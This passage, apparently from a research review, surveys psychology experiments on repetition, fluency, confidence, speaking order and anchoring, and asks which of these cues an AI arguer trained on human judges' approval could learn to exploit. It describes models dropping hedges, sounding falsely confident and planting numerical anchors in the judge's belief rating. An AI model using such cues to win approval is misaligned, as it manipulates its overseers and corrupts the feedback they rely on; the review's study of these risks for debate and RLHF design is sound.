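Other researchers had found the same with different materials. *An initial accuracy focus reduces the effect of prior exposure* (2020) describes an experiment by Brashier and colleagues in which people first rated statements for either interest or truthfulness. Only those who rated interest showed the illusory truth effect. Ye and colleagues pooled 78 effects from experiments in which people judged truth at first exposure and got g = 0.10 (confidence interval −0.03 to 0.23). The effect was 0.42 when people began with an unrelated task and 0.47 when they only read or listened. By the same conversion as before, an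 effect of 0.10 gives a repeated statement a 53% chance of getting the higher rating. At β = 10, such a cue would spread from 10% of answers to about a quarter of them, rather than to nearly 90%.

It is less clear why judging truth helps. Ye and colleagues suggest that the question brings relevant knowledge to mind, so readers rely less on fluency. That fits Brashier's results, where judging truth protected participants at least when they knew enough to check the statements. It fits Bell's results less well, because the brands were invented and participants could know nothing about them. Bell and colleagues prefer the explanation that readers mentally tag each statement as true or false and sometimes recall the tag later. In their second experiment, people still rated statements labelled as advertising slightly lower when they saw them again without the label. In the first, where people had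 only read the statements, the label made no significant difference.

Tags of this kind would fade as people forget, and the protection does seem to fade. Nadarevic and Erdfelder found no illusory truth effect ten minutes after people had judged the statements, but a clear one after a week. Fading would also explain how Hasher and colleagues discovered the effect even though their participants judged truth from the first session, since the next session came two weeks later.

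### What this implies for a judge

A judge deciding which of two arguers is right has a reason to assess each claim on first reading. If the judge does so and gives a verdict in the same sitting, repeating a claim should help the arguer very little. This is an inference, because the experiments used lists of unconnected statements and had people rate every one. Someone reading a long argument usually gives a single verdict at the end, and may examine the main claim but not the dozen claims supporting it, so repetition could still make those seem truer. People who vote between two chatbot answers on a website have even less reason to assess each claim, since the site asks them which answer they prefer.

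Rewarding a change of belief gives some protection against repetition, because the judge rates the main claim before reading the argument. This reward closely matches the second measure in the 2010 meta-analysis, the rise from a person's first rating of a statement to the second. According to Henderson, Simons and Barr, that rise averaged 0.24 when both ratings fell within a day and 0.45 after longer delays, although the difference was not statistically significant. A developer who measured belief again a week later, to check that persuasion lasts, might therefore give repetition more influence over the reward.

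Judges have already heard many claims in conversation or in the news, when nobody was asking them to assess anything, so those claims feel familiar. Being careful during the task may come too late to undo this. Ye and colleagues found little evidence that warnings or extra time at the moment of judgment reduce the effect. Hassan and Barber mention a survey in which 48% of British teachers believed that people use only ten percent of their brains. An answer containing that myth could have an advantage over one containing an unfamiliar correction, even if it states the myth only once.

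A reward model could learn this preference for familiar claims, since popular claims are easy to recognise from their wording. The result would look much like sycophancy, because it is hard to tell a judge who finds a myth familiar from one who firmly believes it. No experiment described here tests whether familiarity sways judges of model answers. However, they first meet a claim casually and are later asked whether it is true, and the laboratory effect is strong under those conditions.

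### Repetition inside one argument

Readers may suspect that a writer who repeats a claim in an argument is trying to persuade them, whereas repetition in a list of trivia looks like an accident of the experiment. Koch and Zerback tested this with a newspaper interview with the founder of a microcredit scheme. The interview stated one, three, five or seven times that microcredits had reduced poverty in emerging nations. According to Hassan and Barber's summary of the results, repetition made the statement itself more believable, but it also lowered belief by making readers trust the speaker less and see an attempt to persuade them.

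The analysis separated these two paths with a statistical model, so the estimated size of each depends on the model's assumptions. Repetition worked better in experiments by DiFonzo and colleagues, who placed rumours in a story. Belief kept rising up to nine repetitions, though by less each time. But each level of repetition used only one statement, so a peculiarity of that statement could have affected the result. A rumour that several characters pass on also seems less like a sales pitch than a founder's praise for his own scheme. For advertisements, Hassan and Barber cite a meta-analysis in which attitudes improved up to about ten exposures and then worsened.

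Henderson, Simons and Barr note that readers may also attribute a statement's ease to repetition rather than truth if they can see that it feels easy only because they have just read it. Both problems should be worse for an arguer who repeats a sentence word for word.

Repetition can make a claim seem truer even when the wording changes. Vogel and colleagues showed people statements such as "The second of Gulliver's travels led to Brobdingnag" and later tested them on reworded versions, such as "Brobdingnag was the second place Gulliver went to in his journeys". People rated the reworded statements as truer than new ones, by 0.43 points on a six-point scale in one experiment and 0.82 in another. Ye and colleagues found no significant difference between the effects of exact repetition and paraphrase. A language model can easily restate a claim in different words, and a reader may mistake the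 restatements for a developing argument.

Repeating a claim's wording makes it seem truer only if the meaning stays the same. Vogel and colleagues describe a study by Unkelbach and Rom in which people read that *Othello* was Verdi's last opera. Afterwards they processed the true statement, that *Falstaff* was his last opera, more quickly because the wording was similar, but believed it less because of the earlier falsehood. Unkelbach and Rom concluded that belief depends on whether a statement matches the connections already stored in memory, rather than on ease itself. Vogel and colleagues reply that fitting a statement into memory is also a kind of ease, which readers feel separately from the ease of making out the words. On either account, an arguer who states a falsehood first might make it more believable and also make the opponent's true claim less believable.

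### Clear print, rhyme and concrete words

If ease makes statements seem true, making them easier to read should also make them seem truer, as repetition does. Reber and Schwarz reported in 1999 that people judged statements truer when the print stood out clearly from its background. Vogel and colleagues replicated this and compared it with repetition. In both experiments, people read trivia statements and later saw paraphrases of them mixed with new statements, in colours that were easy or hard to make out.

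| Experiment | Gain in truth rating from clear print | Gain from repeated content |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.10 | 0.43 |
| Second | 0.24 | 0.82 |

When Vogel and colleagues asked how attractive the statements looked, the pattern reversed. Clear print raised the ratings by 1.00 and 1.28 points, while repeated content raised them by almost nothing and 0.16. They concluded that people rely on the kind of ease that seems relevant to the question. The reviewer in the *Peer Review File* objects that such experiments can't show that ease of meaning has a stronger effect than ease of seeing, because nobody has checked that the two treatments made reading easier by the same amount. A stronger contrast or a weaker repetition might have changed the ranking. But the comparison holds for the treatments Vogel and colleagues used, and it suggests that visual ease would increase an answer's appeal more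 than people's belief in what it states.

McGlone and Tofighbakhsh reported in 2000 that sayings seem truer when they rhyme. A language model can write rhymes, but a saying is a single memorable line about life in general, which is very different from an answer about tax law or an argument over who committed a murder. A rhyme in ordinary expository prose would also stand out, which could make the judge suspicious.

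Concrete wording looked like the most useful of these cues for a written argument, since an arguer can make almost any sentence more concrete. Hansen and Wänke (2010) gave 46 people trivia statements in two versions. For example, one version read "The poet C. Dickens wrote the play Miss Sara Sampson", and the other said that the play "is by" Dickens. Both are false, because Lessing wrote it. "Wrote" was meant to be more concrete because it describes an action that readers can picture. People rated the concrete versions truer, with an effect of 0.48. This effect is measured against how much the difference between the two versions varied from person to person, so it isn't directly comparable with g.

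Henderson (2021), in *Dispelling illusions of truth*, reports two preregistered replications, first published with colleagues in 2019, that tested whether concrete statements seem truer than abstract ones. The researchers translated the original statements, took guidance from one of the original researchers, and analysed data from 246 people in classrooms and 220 online. The effects were 0.08 and 0.11, and neither was statistically significant. On the six-point scale, concrete statements averaged 3.57 and abstract ones 3.54 in the classroom, compared with 3.66 and 3.63 online. Henderson also found that the original paper reported one p-value as 0.041 instead of 0.082.

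The replications rule out an effect close to 0.48, but not a small one. Their confidence intervals reach up to 0.18 and 0.22, and the online data favoured no effect over the original effect by only about two to one. Translation may also have changed the statements, though Henderson's team had raters confirm that the English versions differed in concreteness as intended.

### The four tests

Repeating a claim within an argument does poorly on the first test, moving verdicts, if the judge weighs each claim on first reading. It may do better if the judge skims. Even if repetition changes a belief, it may not change a decision. In *Measuring the effects of misinformation exposure and beliefs on behavioural intentions* (2022), people who had seen invented anti-vaccine headlines several times rated them more accurate than people who had seen them once (d = 0.33), but their intentions to get vaccinated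 were no different. This is less of an obstacle for a model trained to argue and rewarded for the judge's stated belief.

Repetition easily passes the second and third tests. Text can deliver it, though under a word limit each restatement takes space from a new point, and language models already tend to restate their conclusions. Whether it passes the fourth test depends on the opponent, who can repeat claims too and so remove the contrast that the effect seems to need. The opponent can also tell the judge that the claim is false. Ye and colleagues found that when a statement was marked as false at first exposure, people later rated it less true than new statements on average (g = −0.18). Simple "false" or "disputed" labels had no reliable effect, while corrections given at the end of the first phase had a very large one (−1.12, from seven effects). But those corrections came from experimenters,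 and judges have less reason to believe an opponent.

A model is more likely to learn to exploit claims that are already familiar than to rely on restating a claim. Judges have heard familiar claims before the task begins, the model can make them in text, and a base model's training data includes the same popular myths. An opponent defending an unfamiliar truth can't make it as familiar within one debate, though a good explanation might overcome that disadvantage.

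**Easy wording.** The effect of print contrast has replicated, but it fails the second test because an arguer who supplies only text doesn't choose the colours on the judge's screen. Rhyme is possible in text, but base models seldom rhyme when they answer factual questions, so training would have little to amplify. Concrete wording is common in their answers, and no word limit or layout rule would remove it, but the replications give little reason to think that it changes verdicts. Plain wording in general may still help for a better reason, since a judge who understands an argument can follow evidence that jargon would obscure.

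A small effect of concreteness could still matter in training, given enough data. If the 0.03-point difference in the classroom replication were real, the conversion used for repetition would give the concrete version about a 52% chance of the higher rating, the same as the weaker cue in the worked example.

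## Do judges believe the more confident arguer?

Confidence is useful evidence when speakers sound sure mainly about things they know. Suppose someone answers half of all questions correctly, and says "I'm sure" with 60% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones. An answer that comes with "I'm sure" then has a 67% chance of being right, compared with 50% for all answers. Psychologists call speakers *calibrated* if their stated confidence matches how often they are right. The *confidence heuristic* is the habit of treating confidence as a sign of knowledge, and it works well when speakers are calibrated.

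But adding "I'm sure" to a written answer takes no effort, and training on approval could make the phrase useless as a sign that an answer is right. Suppose judges choose the answer that sounds sure 58.6% of the time, whether or not it is right, as with the stronger cue in the earlier worked example. At β = 10, ideal training multiplies the odds of the phrase by about 32. The speaker would then use it with 98% of right answers and 93% of wrong ones, so an answer with the phrase would have only a 51% chance of being right. A listener who still trusted the phrase as much as before would overestimate that chance by 16 percentage points.

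### When listeners find out

In *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers* (Price and Stone, 2004), college students saw forecasts from two fictional financial advisers, who judged how likely each of several stocks was to rise. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated and the other was overconfident. In all three experiments, the students tended to prefer the overconfident one. They thought that adviser knew more, and in the third experiment confidence also affected their impression of how many forecasts the adviser had got right.

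Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007), in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*, found that confidence can backfire. Jarrett (2007), in *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error*, describes their two experiments. In the first, 48 students read one of four versions of a trial transcript, which varied whether a key witness was certain or unsure and whether the witness made a mistake about when a thief had left a room. Students found the certain witness more credible when there was no mistake, but the unsure witness more credible when there was one. The unsure witness who made the mistake led to guilty verdicts as often as the certain witness who didn't. Only about a dozen students read each version, but the second experiment, with 103 people, found the same reversal. Participants at first believed the confident one of two witnesses who contradicted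 each other about a car accident, but switched to the other after learning that both witnesses had been wrong about their own activities earlier that day.

The mistake in the second experiment was unrelated to the accident, but it mattered because it showed that one witness's confidence was a poor guide to accuracy. Tenney, Spellman and MacCoun (2008) concluded that people assume confidence is a valid sign of accuracy until they get evidence about a speaker's calibration, and then rely on that evidence. The ability to use such evidence seems to develop fairly late. In *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration*, adults discredited poorly calibrated informants, but children of five and six did not.

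Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013, *Cheap talk and credibility*) suspected that the two sets of results differed because Tenney's participants could see the errors more easily than Price and Stone's. To test this, they asked people to guess strangers' weights from photographs of the head and shoulders. Each participant made a guess, received an estimate from a fictional adviser who had supposedly seen the whole body, and could then revise the guess. Over five photographs, the adviser was either always right or always wrong, and claimed either about 95% or about 30% confidence. More accurate guesses improved participants' chances of winning $100.

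In the first study, 184 people learned the true weight after each of these photographs. They rated the credibility of a confident adviser who had been wrong at 2.23 out of 5, compared with 2.84 for an unsure adviser who had been just as wrong. In the second study, 377 people either got free feedback on the adviser's accuracy, got no feedback, or could buy it for one lottery ticket per photograph. They could earn at most two tickets per photograph. The table shows how far people moved from their first guess towards the adviser's figure, as an average share of the distance between the two.

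| Feedback on the adviser's accuracy | Confident adviser | Unsure adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| For sale | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| None | 0.93 | 0.60 |

The difference was statistically significant only in the last two rows. Without feedback, an adviser who was always wrong influenced people as much as one who was always right. When people could buy feedback, they did so 22% of the time. They bought it less often when the adviser sounded confident (on average 0.63 times out of a possible five, against 1.58 when the adviser did not). Confidence therefore made people more likely to believe the adviser and less likely to buy feedback that could have shown the advice was wrong.

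Exposure made people rate the confident, wrong adviser as less credible, but they moved no less towards that adviser's figures than towards those of an equally wrong, unsure one. In both studies with free feedback, Sah and colleagues found that accuracy determined how far people moved and confidence made no significant difference. With a few dozen people in each group, the studies could have missed a modest penalty for overconfidence. If there is none, overconfidence helps a model rewarded for changing beliefs when nobody checks its claims, without making it less persuasive when somebody does.

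All of this depends on whether the judge learns that the speaker was wrong, and learns it clearly enough to hold it against them. People who rate chatbot answers for a living usually move on to the next pair without finding out which answers were right. They can look things up, but that takes time, so they are closest to the people in the middle row.

### Unsure advisers and uncertain advice

A speaker can express uncertainty by sounding unsure or by describing the outcome as uncertain. Gaertig and Simmons (2018), in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, separated the two in 11 studies with 4,806 participants. Participants predicted the results of sports games using advice based on betting markets. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* (2020) gives the wording of the advice. Some advisers began with "I am not sure, but I think that",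 while others just said that the Chicago Cubs would win. Separately, some advice was definite and some gave a probability, such as a 57% chance of a Cubs win, or a range of scores.

People thought less of advisers who said they were not sure, but they didn't think less of advice that gave a probability or a range. When choosing between two advisers, they more often picked the one whose advice was uncertain. The exception was the word "probably", which they disliked even from an adviser who otherwise sounded confident. Gaertig and Simmons (2023) later tested numerical forecasts with and without a confidence interval, a range that shows how far off the estimate might be. In all but one of those studies, people were at least somewhat more likely to adopt the forecast with the interval.

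This is encouraging because an honest model needn't lose approval by admitting uncertainty, provided it gives odds instead of apologising. But a dishonest model could invent the odds. Also, the advice in the sports studies was always good, and everyone knows that a baseball game could go either way. On a question with a settled answer, such as the date of a treaty, readers might instead take "57%" as a sign that the writer doesn't know.

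### What readers make of a model's confidence

The probability a language model gives to its chosen answer carries some information about how reliable that answer is. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how much of this information reaches readers. Participants saw a question with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated how likely the answer was to be right. The models were GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 for multiple-choice questions, and GPT-4o for trivia questions.

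The score for each set of confidence ratings is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives 0.50. The models' internal probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78, and the ratings of people who read the models' ordinary explanations scored between 0.59 and 0.60. Readers also overestimated how often the answers were right. People who said they knew a topic better were no better at spotting the models' errors in it.

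In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues prompted the models to write that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", whatever their internal probability. Readers' confidence rose with each step, for every model and both types of question. Readers also trusted a long explanation (typically 64 to 115 words) more than a short one of about 30, and a short one more than an answer with only a statement of confidence. Length made even answers that opened with "I am not sure" more believable. But readers were about as good at telling right answers from wrong with no explanation (scoring 0.57) as with a long one (0.54).

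When the researchers kept only the cases where the wording matched the model's internal probability, readers judged the model's answers more accurately. But their own answers didn't improve, because they knew little about the subject. When they overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time.

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, used conditions closer to those under which developers collect training data. They instructed models to write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides either "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively" or in a cautious and uncertain way. Crowdworkers marked factual errors, and the researchers checked 300 examples more carefully. The crowdworkers missed errors in general, and more of them in assertive texts. They reported more factual errors in cautious texts than in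 ordinary ones, while the researchers found fewer, apparently because the cautious texts were shorter and made fewer factual claims. The researchers knew what they were testing, so their count is an imperfect standard, but it would have to be badly skewed to produce that reversal.

More assertive answers also tended to get higher ratings for overall quality (a correlation of 0.68). This is weaker evidence that assertiveness sways raters than the missed errors are, because better answers may simply sound more assertive. Raters who miss a false statement because it sounds authoritative can't mark the answer down for it.

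### Plain statements and reward models

Readers treat the absence of doubt as confidence, so an arguer can benefit from seeming certain without claiming to be. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, showed 25 people hard questions about capital cities, with only the opening words of an AI's reply. People chose to rely on the reply about 90% of the time, whether it began with something like "I'm certain it's" or a plain "The answer is". When it began with an expression of doubt, about 90% preferred to look the answer up.

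The reward model that Zhou and colleagues examined penalised doubt too. It scored plain statements at 4.03, those expressing certainty at 0.82 and those expressing doubt at −1.86. If those scores follow the Bradley–Terry formula, the plain version would beat the one expressing doubt more than 99% of the time and the one expressing certainty 96% of the time. They found a dislike of hedging, rather than a liking for certainty, in the human preference data used to train such models. A language model trained on this reward should drop its hedges, but it would not be rewarded for adding "I'm 100% certain" to a plain statement.

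The finished chatbots they tested mostly behaved that way. When asked questions in the usual format, nine models from three families expressed certainty or doubt in about 5% of answers. When the prompt required them to show how certain they were, most expressed certainty more often than doubt. This also fits the scores, since a plain statement was no longer an option. Answers that expressed certainty were right 53% of the time and those that expressed doubt 32%, where guessing would give 25%. The wording therefore gave readers some information about accuracy, but those who trusted every answer that expressed certainty would have been wrong nearly half the time.

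*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) compares the confidence that models state as a number before and after RLHF. Their answers varied widely before RLHF and were nearly always high afterward. This is evidence that RLHF raises the confidence models state when asked, but not that it teaches them to adopt a confident tone to persuade. Hosking and colleagues found that Llama 2, which was trained heavily on human preferences, sounded more assertive than other models whose answers people rated equally good. This is weaker evidence about tone, because the models differed in many other ways. The small Llama model that Lamparth and colleagues trained became more confident only when a penalty stopped it from writing longer answers, so the increase in confidence isn't automatic.

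### Do emphatic words explain why models persuade?

Two large experiments in which models competed with human persuaders seem to give conflicting results about confidence. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) had people take a ten-question quiz while chatting with a persuader, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or another participant. Each question had two possible answers, and chance decided whether the persuader had to argue for the right or the wrong one. The best quiz takers and the most successful human persuaders won bonuses.

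When Claude argued for an answer, quiz takers chose it 67.5% of the time, compared with 59.9% when a human did. The gap was wider when the answer was wrong (45.7% for Claude and 35.4% for humans). People who took the quiz alone got 70% right. Those with a persuader got 62% right on questions where a human argued for the wrong answer and 55% where Claude did.

The researchers then counted three kinds of word in the chats: maximizers such as "completely" and "totally", boosters such as "deeply", and hedges such as "maybe". Claude used more maximizers than people did, and quiz takers complied more with persuaders who used them. In the statistical model, Claude's heavier use of maximizers accounted for about 1.5 points of its advantage, or a fifth of it. Claude used fewer boosters and hedges than people did, and neither predicted compliance.

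*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with human persuaders, from laypeople to champion debaters, in conversations about British policy. The models were again more persuasive, but they used fewer maximizers and boosters than the humans, and also fewer hedges. Adjusting for all three did not reduce the models' advantage.

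The models clearly write differently, which could reconcile these results. Liu, Salvi and colleagues also tested DeepSeek v3, which used maximizers even more often than Claude but was less persuasive overall. The newer models also had instructions to persuade by providing information, which may have displaced emphatic words. If some models win without such words, the words can't be necessary, even if other models win while using them.

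The task may also matter. A quiz taker who doesn't know whether Ederle was the first *man* to swim the Channel has little to go on in a chat except how sure the other person sounds. But a conversation about policy gives the reader arguments to weigh. Theories of persuasion from the 1980s would predict that confidence matters more in the quiz. However, the two experiments also differ in their models, instructions and topics, so we can't tell which difference was responsible.

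It is also possible that the maximizers had no effect. Nobody assigned them at random, and as Liu, Salvi and colleagues acknowledge, they may be a proxy for something else in Claude's writing. The human messages were also short, averaging 14 words per question against Claude's 70, so a single "totally" changes a person's count a great deal. Counts of hedges group "maybe" with phrases that give honest odds, although Gaertig and Simmons found that people react to those quite differently. Sounding unsure could therefore make an arguer less convincing even if hedges in general show no effect.

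The data suggest that emphatic words explain at most a small part of why models out-persuade people. This is compatible with the experiments by Steyvers and Hosking, in which changing the wording changed what readers believed or noticed. A model and a human can both gain from sounding sure, in which case confidence won't explain why one is more persuasive.

### What an arguer would learn

By the four tests, omitting hedges is the cue worth learning. It affects whether readers judge an answer to be right, at least when they can't check, though there is little sign that it settles arguments about policy. It can be used in any text, and unlike repetition, it saves words under a length limit. Models already leave out most hedges on simple questions, so training can remove few more there. It can remove more on hard or contested questions, where the base model would sometimes have admitted doubt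 and where a judge most needs to know about that doubt.

An opponent who sounds equally sure removes the difference in confidence. An opponent who can prove that the arguer was confidently wrong might do better still, if judges penalize the error as Tenney's participants did with the witnesses.

Judges sometimes notice that an arguer is wrong even when no opponent points it out. In the quiz experiment, Claude began about 13 points ahead of the human persuaders and lost about a point with each question, mainly because of questions where it argued for the wrong answer. The quiz takers weren't told the right answers until the end, so they had to rely on what they already knew. After they had stayed at least 80% confident in a right answer that Claude argued against, their compliance with Claude fell from 72.6% to 60.5%. The same experience with human persuaders made almost no difference. Zhou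 and colleagues studied a trivia game with feedback, in which an AI gave five confidently wrong answers early on. Players kept scoring worse in later rounds, even though the AI's confidence had become a reliable guide.

Ordinary RLHF would not teach a model to avoid that loss of trust. If a judge prefers a confident falsehood and discovers the error ten questions later, the lost trust lowers the scores of later answers, but the reward for the false answer stays the same. A developer could change this by scoring whole sessions or, when the truth is known, by telling it to judges before they give their verdict.

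## Does it matter which argument a judge hears first?

An arguer can choose how confident to sound, but it usually can't choose whether to speak first. Research on order covers the effect of speaking first, as well as two things an arguer can control. These are where it puts its strongest point and whether it mentions a figure that the judge's own estimate will then drift towards, which psychologists call *anchoring*. An advantage for what comes first is called *primacy*, and an advantage for what comes last is called *recency*.

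### First speaker or last?

Carl Hovland and his colleagues at Yale devoted a book to the question in 1957. According to the encyclopedia entry *Primacy/Recency Effects*, many early experiments found primacy (the first argument had more influence), others found recency (the last one did), and some found neither. Rosnow and Robinson reviewed the research in 1967 and could offer only "an assortment of miscellaneous variables" that favor one effect or the other, as quoted in *Combined Anchoring* (Imhoff and Nickolaus, 2021).

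Norman Miller and Donald Campbell proposed in 1959 that the effect of order depends on timing. According to LibreTexts' *Primacy and Recency Effects*, they edited the transcript of a trial for damages over a defective vaporizer so that everything supporting the plaintiff came in one block and everything supporting the defendant in another. Some people got the second block straight after the first, and others a week later. Some then gave their opinion at once, and others a week later.

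| | Opinion given at once | Opinion given a week later |
|---|---|---|
| Second side follows at once | No clear effect | Primacy |
| Second side follows a week later | Recency | No clear effect |

Forgetting explains the recency effect well enough, since people had just heard one side and had heard the other a week earlier. It explains the primacy effect less well, because after a week both sides were almost equally old, so the first must have had some other advantage. Miller and Campbell also found that what people remembered didn't account for the change in their opinions. Researchers who repeated the experiment in the 1960s generally had more success reproducing the recency effect than the primacy effect.

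Reading two chatbot answers and voting immediately corresponds to the top left cell, where order made no clear difference. If a developer waited a week before asking for the vote, the top right cell would apply, and the answer read first might have an advantage.

The effect of order may also depend on the subject. An entry on the *serial position effect* cites experiments in which primacy was stronger on issues that people found relevant or familiar, while recency was more likely on other issues. If that holds for model answers, people hired to judge arguments on subjects they neither know nor care about would probably favour the last argument.

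### The belief-adjustment model

In 1992, Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn published the best-known theory of when each effect occurs. In their theory, people start from their current belief and adjust it according to how strongly new evidence supports or contradicts it (Adelman, Bresnick and colleagues, *Information Order Effects on Expert Judgment*). A strong belief has more room to fall than to rise, so the more strongly people believe something, the more contradicting evidence lowers the belief and the less supporting evidence raises it (Ibrahim and Shehata, 1993, *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment*).

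Let S be the current belief, between 0 and 1, and let a and b be the strengths of a supporting and an opposing argument. Leaving out the constants that Hogarth and Einhorn use for differences between people, the rule is

$$S_{\text{new}} = S + a(1-S)\ \text{ for support}, \qquad S_{\text{new}} = S - bS\ \text{ for opposition}$$

Suppose a judge starts at 0.5 and hears a supporting argument of strength 0.4, then an opposing one of the same strength. The judge's belief rises by 0.4 × 0.5 to 0.70, then falls by 0.4 × 0.70 to 0.42. In the reverse order, it falls to 0.30, then rises by 0.4 × 0.70 to 0.58. The arguments are equally strong, but the judge ends up favoring the second because the first leaves the belief further to move in the second's direction.

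The gap between the two orders is 0.16. Algebra shows that it equals ab, the product of the arguments' strengths, whatever the judge believed at the start. Order should therefore matter a lot when two opposing arguments are both strong, and very little when either is weak. It shouldn't matter at all when both arguments support the same side, since each then removes a fixed share of the remaining doubt. *Order Effects and the Evaluation Bias in Legal Decision Making* (Wojciechowski, White and colleagues, 2025) points out that a judge who followed Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities, would reach the same conclusion in either order, even with conflicting evidence.

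All this assumes that the judge updates after every argument. A judge who gives a single verdict at the end may instead form one overall impression, in which early evidence tends to weigh more. Hogarth and Einhorn therefore predicted primacy for short, simple sequences with one verdict. Complicated evidence should produce recency instead, because people can't hold it all in mind and so update after each piece even when they give only one verdict. Long sequences should shift judgments towards primacy, because people tire and later items move them less.

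The step-by-step predictions have mostly been accurate. *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) reports recency when the evidence conflicted. The effect was larger when the items were further apart in value, as the product rule implies, and it persisted after training meant to help people understand the task. But Wojciechowski and colleagues describe a recency effect in medical diagnosis that Heard, Rakow and Foulsham did not find when they re-examined it in a different format. One of their explanations was that the original researchers had asked for an initial judgment, which may have given participants a starting point to adjust from.

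The single-verdict predictions are harder to test because researchers have to classify the evidence as simple or complicated, and short or long, before they see the results. If they classify it afterwards, they can make almost any result fit.

### What mock jurors do

Wojciechowski and colleagues review experiments in which people play jurors, and more of those they cite found recency than primacy. McKenzie and colleagues (2002) had people rate the probability of guilt after a strong prosecution case and a weak defence. The average rating was 0.72 when the prosecution went first and 0.75 when it went last. Under the product rule, a weak defence should produce a gap that small. Costabile and Klein (2005) found that incriminating evidence, admissible or not, led to more guilty verdicts when it came late in the trial, perhaps partly because people remembered late evidence better.

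Early evidence can also change what later evidence seems to mean. Carlson and Russo (2001) found that people with a tentative verdict saw the same evidence as more consistent with that verdict than other people did. In an experiment by Charman and colleagues (2015), DNA evidence of guilt affected people's ratings of a later alibi more than DNA evidence of innocence did. The simple version of the belief-adjustment model leaves this out because it gives each argument a fixed strength.

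Pennington and Hastie (1992) argued that evidence has no general advantage from being heard first or last in a trial. Mock jurors reached stronger and more confident verdicts when the evidence followed the order of the story. Those verdicts also tended to agree with the bulk of the evidence, so telling events in sequence may help the side that deserves to win. This order could still mislead a judge if only the wrong side's case makes a good story.

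Asking judges for their opinion partway through can affect the result. In an experiment with summaries of real cases, Wojciechowski and colleagues found that people rated a piece of evidence more extremely if they had just evaluated the opposing evidence rather than only read it. The effect was as strong in lawyers and judges as in laypeople. A developer who collects a verdict after each turn of a debate might therefore increase the last speaker's advantage.

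### An order effect in AI debates?

Liu and colleagues' 2026 detective debates seem to show a strong primacy effect, with 61% of all human judges choosing the side that spoke first. Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. In debates without any added cue, the figures were 75% and 32%.

A judge who updated turn by turn should have favored the second speaker instead. In the belief-adjustment model, four alternating arguments of strength 0.4 lower belief in the first speaker's side from 0.50 to 0.39. But these judges gave one verdict after the last turn. In that case, Hogarth and Einhorn predict primacy, where earlier arguments have more influence, as long as the material is short and simple. Their prediction could apply here if a six-turn argument about a missing necklace meets that condition.

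The bigger problem is that the apparent order effect may have arisen because the culprit was easier to identify in the stories where the true side spoke first. Liu and colleagues used only four stories and kept the speaking order the same in every version of a story. The true side spoke first in two of them. Among judges who explained their verdicts, accuracy was 72% and 66% in those two stories and 51% and 29% in the other two. The last two differed by 22 percentage points, as much as the supposed effect of order, even though they had the same speaking order. Liu and colleagues say their balanced design avoids confounding, but with four stories it can't separate order from difficulty. Running each story in both orders would have separated them.

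Experiments with language models in place of people give conflicting results on whether speaking first or last is more persuasive. *When Order Matters* (2026) reports that a strong model debating two weaker ones had 21 percentage points more influence when it spoke first than when it spoke last. In *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), the first speaker's politics shifted the other models' attitudes in the opening rounds, but the difference had mostly disappeared by the closing remarks. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had both debaters write each turn at the same time because earlier work suggested that judges favour a second speaker who can see and answer the first.

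### Anchors

In the classic demonstration of anchoring, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) spun a wheel of fortune to produce a number, asked people whether some quantity was above or below it, and then asked them to estimate the quantity. Higher numbers tended to produce higher estimates. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* combines 2,601 effects and puts the average at g = 0.825 (95% confidence interval 0.765 to 0.884), more than twice the estimate for repetition. The average stays large after correction for publication bias. An effect of 0.825 would mean that a person who saw a high number gave a higher estimate than one who saw a low number about 72% of the time.

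The anchoring effect shrinks or disappears when people happen to see a number without comparing anything to it. Li, Maniadis and Sedikides' *Anchoring in Economics* also reports that later studies found weaker and less consistent effects on what people will pay or accept than early studies did.

An arguer would do better with a number relevant to the question. Bystranowski, Janik and Próchnicki conclude from a meta-analysis that salient numbers can influence damages and prison terms, though several factors may change how much. Imhoff and Nickolaus tested whether the side that names its number first gains more. They gave 475 German law students a manslaughter file that included a sentencing demand from each side, and varied both the demands and their order. All figures are in months.

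| Prosecution demand | Defence demand | Average sentence, prosecution first | Average sentence, defence first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 105 | 75 | 89.5 | 87.9 |
| 153 | 75 | 102.9 | 102.6 |
| 153 | 27 | 84.7 | 85.8 |

The average sentence rose by 13 to 15 months when the prosecution asked for four more years, and fell by 17 to 18 months when the defence asked for four years less. Speaking order made no significant difference, so an anchor doesn't have to come first to work. Sentences also varied more when the demands were further apart, which suggests that each demand drew some of the students towards it, rather than every student choosing a sentence midway between the two.

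The students could reread either demand, which may have weakened an order effect, but a judge with a debate transcript on screen can do the same. Being swayed by a demand may also not be a bias at all. Imhoff and Nickolaus acknowledge that a lawyer's demand is also expert advice, and that following it partway may be reasonable. For a trained arguer, the important question is whether an unfounded figure sways the judge just as much. The wheel of fortune experiment suggests that it can, at least if the judge stops to compare the figure with the truth.

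Many of the questions that judges settle don't have numerical answers. Liu and colleagues tested a looser kind of anchoring, in which one side organised its case around facts from its opening, but the result was inconclusive. When an arguer is rewarded for changing a judge's belief, however, the judge reports that belief as a number. An arguer that wrote "the evidence puts this at about 95%" would give the judge an anchor for the rating that determines the arguer's reward. None of these experiments tests the effect of such an anchor, but it would be easy to check by varying the figure and keeping the argument the same.

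### What a coin toss fixes

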